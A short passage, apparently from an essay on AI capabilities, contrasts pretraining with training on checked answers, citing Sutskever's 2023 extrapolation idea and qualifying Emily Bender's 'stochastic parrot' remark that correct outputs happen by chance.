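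Sutskever suggested in 2023 that a model trained only to predict text might exceed human performance. If asked what a person of exceptional insight would do, a good enough model might extrapolate from ordinary people to someone who doesn't exist. The proof can't test this idea, because training that rewards correct answers could also explain the proof. Such training can make a line of reasoning more likely even if nobody has ever written it.

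Training on checked answers rewards correctness directly, at least in subjects where someone can build a reliable check. This is a reason to qualify a remark Emily Bender made in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. When a model's output is correct, she said, "that is just by chance". Her remark fits pretraining better, because pretraining rewards a false sentence as much as a true one if both appear in the data, and a correct answer may then reflect only what people happened to write.
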